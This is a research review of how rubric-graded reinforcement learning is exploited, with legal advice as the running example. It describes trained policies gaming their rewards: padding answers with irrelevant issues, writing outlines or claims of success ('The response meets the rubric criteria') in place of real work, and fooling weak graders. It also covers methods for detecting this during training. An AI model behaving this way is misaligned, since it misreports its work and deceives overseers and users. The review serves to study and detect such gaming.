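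### Honest uncertainty and hedging

A rubric that penalises hedging can still be exploited. Qin and colleagues tested a generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging. On 45 especially hard tasks, attackers exploited it 64 per cent of the time. When the researchers turned each task's certificate into a rubric, attackers exploited none of the 45. That second result was partly guaranteed, because the verifier relied on the same certificate. Still, the comparison suggests that a rubric has to specify which points the evidence leaves open, since a general preference for firm answers also rewards made-up ones.

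An early certificate for a task on vitamin D accepted the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was insufficient to show whether it does. The researchers corrected the certificate to reject any unsupported conclusion, whether that it does or does not.

A tester could write two versions of the founder's question, one without the engineer's contract and one with it attached. The contract defines a competitor as a company that processes payments, which the founder's company does not do.

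| Statement in the answer | Contract missing | Contract attached |
|---|---|---|
| "The clause does not cover your company." | Unsupported | Correct |
| "That depends on how the contract defines a competitor, so check before you make an offer." | Correct | Ignores the contract |
| "Your company may or may not count as a competitor." | Empty | Empty |

A good rubric would credit the hedged statement when the contract is missing and the definite statement when it is supplied. A blanket penalty for hedging would mark down the hedged statement in both versions. A tester can recognise an answer that hedges everything because it stays the same when the contract is added.

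Qin and colleagues included 48 answerable tasks to test whether rubrics reward needless refusal. Three models each wrote a rubric for each task, and under all 144 rubrics the correct answer scored higher than both a polished refusal and a confident wrong answer. But the generic rubric also passed this check on the tasks where they tried it, so the check rules out only very bad rubrics.

They also asked the attacker to write persuasive refusals to answerable questions. In 11 of 36 attempts, it gave the correct answer instead. The scoring rule would have counted these correct answers as failures of the rubric. A legal tester who asks a model to hedge on settled law may have the same problem, and should confirm that the answer hedges before scoring it.

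### The evidence from law

Nagl concludes that no model grader using a rubric is yet robust to manipulation. He counts padding, copied case facts and fake authorities as manipulation. His ratings draw partly on evidence from other fields, so his conclusion doesn't establish that a legal rubric has ever ranked a list above focused advice.

The closest legal example comes from a Polish exam on public procurement appeals. A model grader gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments that the exam committee had failed with 8 to 37 points. The gap of at least 48 points on each judgment is far larger than the usual disagreement between human examiners.

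The exam didn't test enumeration, because the three judgments were ordinary attempts, not answers written to gain marks by listing many issues, and nobody varied the number of issues while keeping everything else the same. The totals also don't show whether the grader awarded undeserved points or the marking scheme failed to penalise faults. Finding an inversion, where a worse answer outscores a better one, would require a better answer to the same task, and the comparison included only failed judgments. To test enumeration, someone could take a judgment that the committee had passed, add marginal issues in steps, and have both the committee and the model grade every version.

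The legal benchmarks described earlier (LexRubric, PLawBench, LEGIT and JudgmentBench) all score answers from models that were trying to do the task, so none of them provides an inversion rate for answers that deliberately list everything.

Without penalties, extra headings can't lower a score. This is arithmetic, so it holds in any field. The finding that graders can agree on scores even when a rubric is easy to fool should also apply to legal work, because agreement measures consistency in any field. Penalising all hedging is probably dangerous in legal work too, since clients often leave out facts on which the answer depends.

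The success rates in these studies don't carry over to legal rubrics, where enumerative answers could succeed more or less often than these attacks did. PReMISE's criteria apply to many kinds of chat, while a legal rubric usually covers one set of facts. Models wrote the rubrics in the other two studies, and lawyers might leave fewer gaps. The attackers could also invent facts, omit warnings or misuse citations, whereas an enumerative answer has to state the law correctly, which should make legal rubrics harder to attack. But many legal criteria give points for naming an issue, which requires no deception.

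## How can drift toward enumeration be detected during training?

A rubric that scores a prepared kitchen-sink answer above focused advice rewards listing, but a model trained on it won't necessarily start to list. Training builds on the policy's own attempts, so it can produce a form of listing that no tester wrote. The founder might get focused advice with extra issues added to every sentence: "Before you make an offer, and quite apart from payroll tax and export controls, check how the contract defines a competitor." The policy may also never pick up a habit that the reward favors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a particular habit, such as self-praise, to the reward in each of eight training runs. In two of the runs, the policy never picked up the habit.

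Testers therefore have to watch a policy while it trains. The experiments below used tasks from medicine, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. None used legal tasks, and the legal protocol is a proposal that borrows their methods.

### What to record at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. The tester sets aside, say, 40 tasks that never appear in training and has every checkpoint answer them with the same prompt and settings. With four answers per task and a checkpoint every 20 steps, a 600-step run yields 31 sets of 160 answers, or 4,960 in all. A few of the tasks should ask for a checklist, because a policy that lists only when the client wants a list has not drifted.

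For each answer, the tester records the rubric score and five other things:

- the number of issues raised, each counted as a self-contained question
- issue precision
- the share of words spent on the leading issue, meaning the one that lawyers marked beforehand as most likely to decide the matter
- whether the answer commits to a recommendation
- the length in words

No single measure detects every form of listing. A policy that learns to hedge everything may raise the same number of issues but stop making recommendations. One that learns to write bare lists may produce shorter answers. One that learns to add a list below good advice will still make a recommendation, and only the issue count, the precision and the share of words will change much.

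A language model can do the counting, but the tester must use the same version throughout. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that can check whether the grader's scoring has changed. The tester rescores a fixed set of reference answers during training and subtracts from one the correlation between the new and original scores. A result near zero means the grader still applies the criterion as it did at the start. The survey also presents this as a way to detect a policy that games the criteria, which seems doubtful. The reference answers don't depend on the policy, so with an unchanged grader the result would stay near zero even if the policy listed fifty issues.

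Since 4,960 answers are too many for lawyers to read, they can compare answers from the first, middle and last checkpoints in blind pairs, with the same precautions about length as before.

### Telling drift from better coverage

A rising issue count may mean that answers are improving, since a model that used to miss the risk of a court order may have learned to mention it. In an invented example, two training runs start from the same model, and each task has a rubric of eight issues worth one point each. The figures are averages per answer, except for precision, which is the total number of issues that match the rubric divided by the total number raised.

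| Measure | Both runs, step 0 | Run A, step 600 | Run B, step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Issues raised | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Issues that belong | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Issue precision | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.39 |
| Words on the leading issue | 40% | 34% | 9% |
| Answers with a recommendation | 85% | 90% | 50% |
| Length in words | 350 | 520 | 900 |

The rubric scores are identical, but run A improved its coverage and run B drifted. The clearest difference is in the precision of the added issues. If an answer raises *N* issues on average and *B* of them belong, this is

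$$\frac{B_{\text{later}} - B_{\text{earlier}}}{N_{\text{later}} - N_{\text{earlier}}}$$

Run A added three issues, and all three belong, so its value is 1.0. Run B added thirteen issues, including the same three, so its value is 0.23. That is little better than padding the founder's advice with random marginal issues, since one in six of those matched the rubric.

The share of words on the leading issue fell in both runs, as it tends to when an answer covers more issues. But run A's answers now have about 177 words on that issue, up from 140, while run B's have 81. A falling share is a warning sign only if the number of words also falls or the lawyers find the discussion less thorough.

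The tester should calculate the precision of added issues separately for successive stretches of training, for example every 100 steps. A policy may first learn to find relevant issues and only later learn to pad its answers, and an average over the whole run would hide this change.

### Comparison runs

The table shows that run B drifted, but not why. The tester can check whether the missing penalty was responsible by repeating the run with a rubric that deducts points for irrelevant issues, while keeping everything else the same. If the policy stops adding irrelevant issues, the missing penalty probably caused the drift. If it still adds them, the cause may be the grader, or the new penalty may be too small.

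A second comparison controls for length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers nearly tripled in length as credit on presence criteria rose, though that correlation doesn't establish a cause. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on the same medical rubrics with different graders. Before training, 4 per cent of its answers reached 4,000 characters. Afterwards, the share ranged from 16 to 97 per cent across four graders, so a comparison run also needs to use the same grader.

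With GPT-4o mini as the grader, a length penalty during training reduced the share from 43 to 0.2 per cent, and the score on a health benchmark rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. This suggests the extra length was unnecessary. But the evaluation truncated answers at 1,024 tokens (about 4,000 characters), so the longer answers may have lost points because their endings were missing.

On legal questions, a length penalty could make enumeration harder to detect. A bare list of twenty headings takes about 60 words, so a policy trained with the penalty might replace long answers that raise every possible issue with short lists. The tester should therefore measure issues per hundred words as well as length.

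Finally, each kind of run needs to be repeated several times with different random seeds. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers it accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the share didn't rise. If drift appeared in 60 per cent of runs on legal tasks, the chance of missing it would be 40 per cent with one run, about 6 per cent with three, and about 1 per cent with five.

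### Best-of-n selection

A rubric's author may not be able to afford several training runs. Best-of-n selection is a cheaper test that requires no training. The tester samples *n* answers to a question from an ordinary model, keeps the one with the highest rubric score, and checks how the number of issues in the kept answer changes as *n* grows.

A single pool of answers is enough for every value of *n*. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses *N* = 256 answers per prompt, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. If someone draws *n* of them at random and keeps the best, the answer at rank *i* is the one kept with probability

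$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The expected issue count is the sum of each answer's count multiplied by its *P<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose four answers raise 4, 6, 9 and 13 issues, ordered from lowest score to highest. With *n* = 1, the expected count is the plain average, 8. With *n* = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the expected count is 10.5. With *n* = 4, it is 13. The tester should plot precision and the rate of recommendations in the same way, because a rising count alone could again reflect better coverage. The tester can also compare rubrics with little extra work by rescoring the same pool with penalties for irrelevant issues and checking whether the curve flattens.

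Zhou exposed a judge's weakness through best-of-n selection alone, using 120 programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without seeing the tests used to check them. With one program per problem, the share the model accepted exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 percentage points. When the model picked the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

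But best-of-n can choose only among answers the model already writes. If none of 256 answers is a bare list, the test can't show that a bare list would win, whereas training can move toward one in small steps. It also applies limited pressure. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of kept answers has moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is at most

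$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this value as the distance itself. The value is 1.8 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 256, so multiplying the number of answers by 16 adds only 2.7.

The same amount of divergence can have different effects in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied learned reward models instead of rubrics, found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve answers and to over-optimise them. The relationship between the optimised score and a more trusted score was similar for both methods. Best-of-n may therefore show what kind of answer a rubric favours, but it can't predict at which training step a policy will start writing such answers.

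Ties are another problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the grader ties all four, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. A flat issue curve could likewise mean that the rubric gave most answers the same score, so the tester should report how often answers tied for the top score.

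Ties affect training as well, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that gave each criterion a yes or no with graders that rated it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of the two graders tested, ratings were less accurate but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also produced fewer ties, which may explain the better policies. A grader's accuracy on fixed answers therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in training. If the issue count rises and precision falls in best-of-n, that is reason enough to revise a rubric, but a flat curve doesn't rule out drift during training.

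### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. Every 20 training steps, the model answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both the training grader (GPT-4o mini) and a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored the answers. The stronger grader didn't supply the reward because it costs 20 times as much per token. The researchers also recorded the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met and the stronger grader rejects.

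In medicine, both of the largest model's scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 by step 600. A grader that is always too generous by the same amount can't produce this pattern, because the two curves would be parallel. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern could arise if the stronger grader's errors change with the policy's style.

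Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and grades all answers to a given question on the same remaining criteria. The next table compares the largest model's averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Stronger grader's score | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half removed | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 50.4% | 37.3% |
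| Science, about half removed | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none.

Nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers also tested a variant that drops similarly worded criteria together. In the one setting where they ran both kinds of dropout twice, the variant scored 2.8 points higher in one pair of runs and 1.1 points lower in the other.

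The study doesn't measure enumeration. It reports that late answers from the full-rubric runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and that in science all of them reached the length limit, but it doesn't count issues or topics. The overclaim fraction also wouldn't detect the founder's list of twenty, because it detects grader error and the list exploits a gap in the rubric.

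Dropout probably wouldn't help much against the list either. If half of the founder's eight criteria are removed at random, the list's expected score is still 0.875 and the focused answer's is still 0.50. Of the 70 ways to keep four criteria, the list scores higher in 57, the two answers tie in 12, and the focused answer scores higher in one. Yang and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. They show that dropout adds the most noise to the reward when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion and the least when it is spread over many. An enumerative answer's advantage is usually spread over many.

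### CHERRL

Wang and colleagues' training setup, CHERRL, makes it easier to tell when exploitation starts because the researchers know what the policy can exploit. One grader scores the answer against the rubric. Another checks for a planted habit, and the reward rises by 0.5 if it finds one. The researchers planted four habits (particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a three-part format) in two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health.

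They date the start of exploitation to the first step at which the total reward exceeds the rubric score by a set margin and the habit appears in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. They then had a language-model agent estimate when exploitation began from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, without telling it about the habit or the separate rubric score.

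| Tasks | Planted habit | Onset (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |

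The agent's estimates are at most six steps outside the range. Two simpler monitors, which looked at a few answers from one step at a time, each missed three of the six cases. The agent did better because it compared early and late answers, formed a guess about what had changed, and then searched the steps in between. In an exploratory run, another model compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed an onset at step 631 when it was actually at step 116. A legal tester can follow the agent's procedure by hand, finding the stretch where the issue count rises and reading the highest-scoring answers on either side of it.

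CHERRL doesn't measure enumeration either. Its bonus imitates a biased grader, not a rubric that fails to penalise irrelevant issues. The closest habit to enumeration is the three-part format, but the indicator for it excludes ordinary numbered or bulleted lists of three because many tasks call for them.

One finding suggests looking for enumeration early in training. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was much less common in good answers than in others, and the policies took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting it. The other four exploited habits were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policies began exploiting them between steps 68 and 301. Raising many issues goes with a high score on an issue-spotting rubric from the beginning, so if the pattern holds, drift could begin early. The evidence comes from only six runs, but checking early checkpoints takes little effort.

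A tester could also induce enumeration by giving a bonus to any answer that raises more than fifteen issues, then see how quickly the checkpoint measures detect it. The test should include runs without drift to measure how often false alarms occur. Wang and colleagues' results can't show the false-alarm rate for their agent, because they tested it only on the six runs in which the policy had exploited the bonus.

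## What happens to answers when a model is trained against a rubric?

The fullest study of this question is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in May 2026. They trained models on medical and science rubrics and compared the answers before and after training. Rubric scores rose, but judges who didn't see the rubrics mostly preferred the answers from before training. The study measured length, factual claims and quality ratings. It didn't count issues or cover law, so it is only indirect evidence about legal lists.

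### Two graders and a panel

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric from a collection called RubricHub. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the grader, with GPT-4o mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

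A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

The panel never supplied the reward. Every 25 steps, it applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

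$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in F_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here *C<sub>t</sub>* is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the training grader credits at checkpoint *t* but didn't at the checkpoint before. *F<sub>t</sub>* is the set of criteria in *C<sub>t</sub>* that the answer fails to meet according to all three panel models, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the weight of criterion *c*. For example, if a policy newly earns credit for four equally weighted issues in the founder's rubric, but its answer raises only three of them according to all three panel models, the rate is 25 per cent.

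| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while the training grader's score kept climbing. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The paper reports that the weak-grader policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores it gives imply about a fifth. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in the exploitation rate when trained with the weak grader.

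The rate is a share, so it can also rise because a policy runs out of genuine improvements. The panel also isn't clearly better than the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy measures for "met" and "not met" verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent of credit that the strong grader gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. The weak grader agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 and 74.5.

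### How the graders went wrong

Across the four runs, the whole panel rejected the credit given in 53,447 cases. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The table illustrates each type with invented criteria for the founder.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Text that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Says that the payments firm could sue her company and how to lower the risk | "The payments firm could sue you." |
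| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why trade secrets matter in this hire | "Take care with trade secrets." |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the clause turns on how the contract defines a competitor | "Competition may be an issue." |

Two narrower kinds of error within these types would most help an answer that only lists issues. In 21.1 per cent of all cases, the grader checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. In another 16.6 per cent, it accepted a main claim without the required reason or qualification. A heading such as "Trade secrets" could earn credit through either error.

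The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A legal tester who switches to a better grader should therefore expect the same kinds of mistakes, including undeserved points for headings, but fewer of them.

### The self-internalization gap

Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same answer from the prompt alone:

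$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{average of } \big(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

Each *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token, and *ℓ*<sup>cond</sup> is the one computed with the rubric included. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is learning to write from the prompt alone what it would write if it were also given the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The two also peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run. With a weak grader, a developer who watched only the training score would have trained for too long.

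The gap between a policy's answers with and without the criteria in view can show that the policy has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong thing. This seriously limits its use for detecting enumeration. If a rubric rewards listing, the policy will write lists when it sees the criteria, and a closing gap then means that it has learned to list without seeing them.

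The experiment also checks how well the rubric-aware writer stands in for a policy late in training. When the untrained model could see the medical criteria, the panel scored its answers 0.75. The policy trained with the weak grader never scored above about 0.38 without seeing the criteria. In science the figures were 0.65 and about 0.36. A rubric-aware writer may therefore exploit a rubric much more fully than a trained policy does.

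### The same judges with and without the rubric

Better grading removes undeserved credit, but it can't fix a rubric that gives credit for the wrong things. To separate the two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

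Excluding ties, on 304 of 432 prompts the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. The reverse happened on eight prompts.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
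| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers covered more but wandered from the question and took longer to read, as one would expect from a model that has started to list. All three judges agreed on whether completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality rose or fell. Training with the weak grader reduced overall quality about twice as much in medicine and five times as much in science than training with the strong one. The best result came from the science model trained with the strong grader, which still won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

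However, the judges' instructions favored shorter answers. The judges had to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That rule is sensible, but it means the judges weren't neutral about long lists, the main issue here. In JudgmentBench, lawyers without such instructions chose the longer answer more often than not, even after the researchers had reversed which answer was longer. Nobody knows whether those lawyers would have rejected the trained model's answers.

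On HealthBench prompts the decline was much smaller, with overall quality falling by 0.24 points and relevance by 0.27. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which contain more absence criteria. The prompts themselves are a likelier explanation, because the policy didn't train on those rubrics and the judges rating quality didn't see them. Answers to HealthBench prompts also grew less, by a factor of 1.7.

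### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest was unclassified. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent.

The next table shows how much of each kind of criterion the policy satisfied before and after training with the strong grader. The last column is the weight times the change, which gives the points each kind added to the total score out of 100.

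| What the criterion checks | Weight | Before | After | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| The absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
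| Correctness throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |

The policy improved most on disclaimers and topic mentions, which take little knowledge to produce. But specific claims carried so much weight that they account for almost half of the total gain. Topic mentions and lists of items together account for less than a third, so the higher score didn't come mainly from naming things, even though the answers became worse overall.

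A rubric like the founder's is more vulnerable to answers that list everything, because all eight of its criteria are topic mentions. In the medical rubrics, such criteria held only 3.3 per cent of the weight, and performance on them rose by 23 percentage points. If legal training followed the same pattern, it would reward adding headings even more strongly. Rubrics such as LexRubric's, which often require an explanation or a particular ranking, look more like the medical ones.

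During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers compared each prompt's answers across eight checkpoints, subtracting the prompt's own average so that differences in difficulty between prompts wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting these criteria didn't correlate with the share of claims that were wrong. The trained policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Meeting absence criteria had no relationship with length or the number of claims.

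These correlations don't show that presence criteria caused the growth. Length and presence credit both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Mahmoud and colleagues call their account of the mechanism a hypothesis and suggest testing it by changing the weights or adding penalties. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

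### From longer answers to more issues

A longer answer with more claims doesn't necessarily raise more issues. The focused advice to the founder could triple in length by explaining in more detail how courts treat non-compete clauses. A drop in the relevance rating makes it less likely that the added length is this kind of detail, but a judge could also lower the rating for repetition or generic disclaimers.

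*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing whether naming things raises the score. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, one small change at a time, and rescored them with the kind of weighted sum that an issue-spotting rubric uses. A harmless paraphrase moved the score by about one point, so changes of that size mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Change in score |
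|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

An answer therefore scores higher if it drops its main advice and names one more item. In the founder's case, that would mean deleting the advice to check the contract's definition of a competitor and adding the words "inducing breach of contract". "Possible litigation" would probably be too vague to earn credit. Each added name also lowered the answer's score on a separate rating of redundancy, so the original writer hadn't missed a way to improve the answer without a drawback.

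The paper then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on RubricHub's medical rubrics with three random seeds. It measured coverage with HealthBench's ordinary criteria and appropriateness with physicians' criteria not used in training. For example, an appropriate answer might have to state clearly that the patient needs emergency care, without burying this in other text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became about four times as long. In separate training runs, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps. Told only "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

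Length alone didn't explain the decline. When the researchers halved the response limit, answers became 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Changing how the points were combined, without rewording any criterion, recovered about a third of the loss. So Mahmoud and colleagues may be right that missing penalties matter, but the weighted sum itself also seems to contribute to the decline.

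The repeated runs are a clear advantage over the Scale AI study, but language models still did the judging, and the result can depend on which model judges. In science, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of pairs, while another preferred it in 90.3 per cent. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7 and 93.6 per cent of pairs. Lawyers would have to judge whether training had made a legal model's answers worse.

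### Claims and outlines instead of answers

A model can also earn credit by describing an answer that it never gives. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on health and science rubrics. In one method, they first trained the small model to imitate complete answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then trained the small model against the rubric with reinforcement learning.

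On the science questions, these policies increasingly praised their own work. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one policy wrote that it had presented the count, derived the distribution and labelled every section, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." Its answer contained no derivation, but the grader, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. Another policy's answer included formulas and scored 0.648.

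By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the answers. The researchers had the same grader re-mark the flagged answers with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims of correctness alone, and the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In 41.2 per cent of the groups that GRPO compares, all eight answers had originally received full marks, so the rubric score did not reward a real derivation more than a description of one.

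In a separate run, the larger model had instructions to write a complete answer, without being told to maximise the score. The policy trained from its answers began to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it produced bullet points telling someone to discuss performance, provide an example and give a final answer. The grader awarded 30 out of 30. By the end of training, 42.6 per cent of answers contained at least five bullet points that began with such instructions, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. (Some of the flagged answers may have been proper advice, since a client sometimes needs a list of steps.)

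These outlines are the closest thing in this evidence to a bare issue list. A legal version might read: "Discuss whether the clause is enforceable. Explain the trade secret risk. Recommend whether to make the offer." A careless grader could credit it even on a criterion that requires a recommendation. But the outlines got credit because of grader error, which stricter grading can catch, not because of a rubric gap like the one in the founder's example.

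How a model was prepared before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also prepared policies by training them to match the larger model's predictions at each token of answers the policies wrote themselves. After the same kind of reinforcement learning with the same grader, the filter flagged only 1.7 per cent of these policies' science answers, and regrading barely changed the score. Since one model may learn to game a rubric that another mostly does not, a tester should start from the model that the developer plans to train.

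Similar behaviour had appeared earlier in *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025), a study of instruction following. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, models in that study wrote verbose self-evaluations that fooled the graders.

### When training doesn't lengthen or dilute answers

Answers grow longer often enough that some researchers plan for it. In early experiments for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), research plans became much longer. The paper explains that a longer plan is more likely to address more rubric items and that language-model graders tend to favour length. The final method does not limit the length of the model's thinking, but it penalises a plan that exceeds a strict limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that length stayed stable with a length penalty but grew without bound without one.

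*Health-SCORE* (2026) shows that rubric training doesn't have to produce long answers, even in medicine. Training a model on health conversations with rubric-based rewards shortened its average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, or to 425 with rubrics written by people. But according to the paper, shorter answers can still take shortcuts, and the founder's list of twenty headings would fit easily into 364 tokens. Length alone therefore doesn't show whether these answers became more focused.

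Training can also improve answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training against the same kind of weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric almost never preferred the untrained model's writing. One possible reason is that naming an item had no detectable effect on scores under the writing rubrics, whereas in medicine it raised them about a third as much as adding real substance did. But naming items didn't raise scores in science either, and answers there still got worse because the trained model added correct material that nobody had asked for. The paper doesn't establish why writing was different.

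Legal advice could resemble any of these fields. A rubric that gives credit for naming issues looks most like the medical case. One that requires applying the law to the facts looks more like science, where the risk is a long answer full of sound but unnecessary analysis. Such an answer is close to one that lists everything.

### Training runs in law

Researchers have begun to use rubrics in legal training, but for purposes that don't settle the question. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a search agent, a model that consults four legal databases before predicting a court's judgment. Its reward combines three parts:

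$$R = \lambda_o R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_f R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_r R_{\text{rubric}}$$

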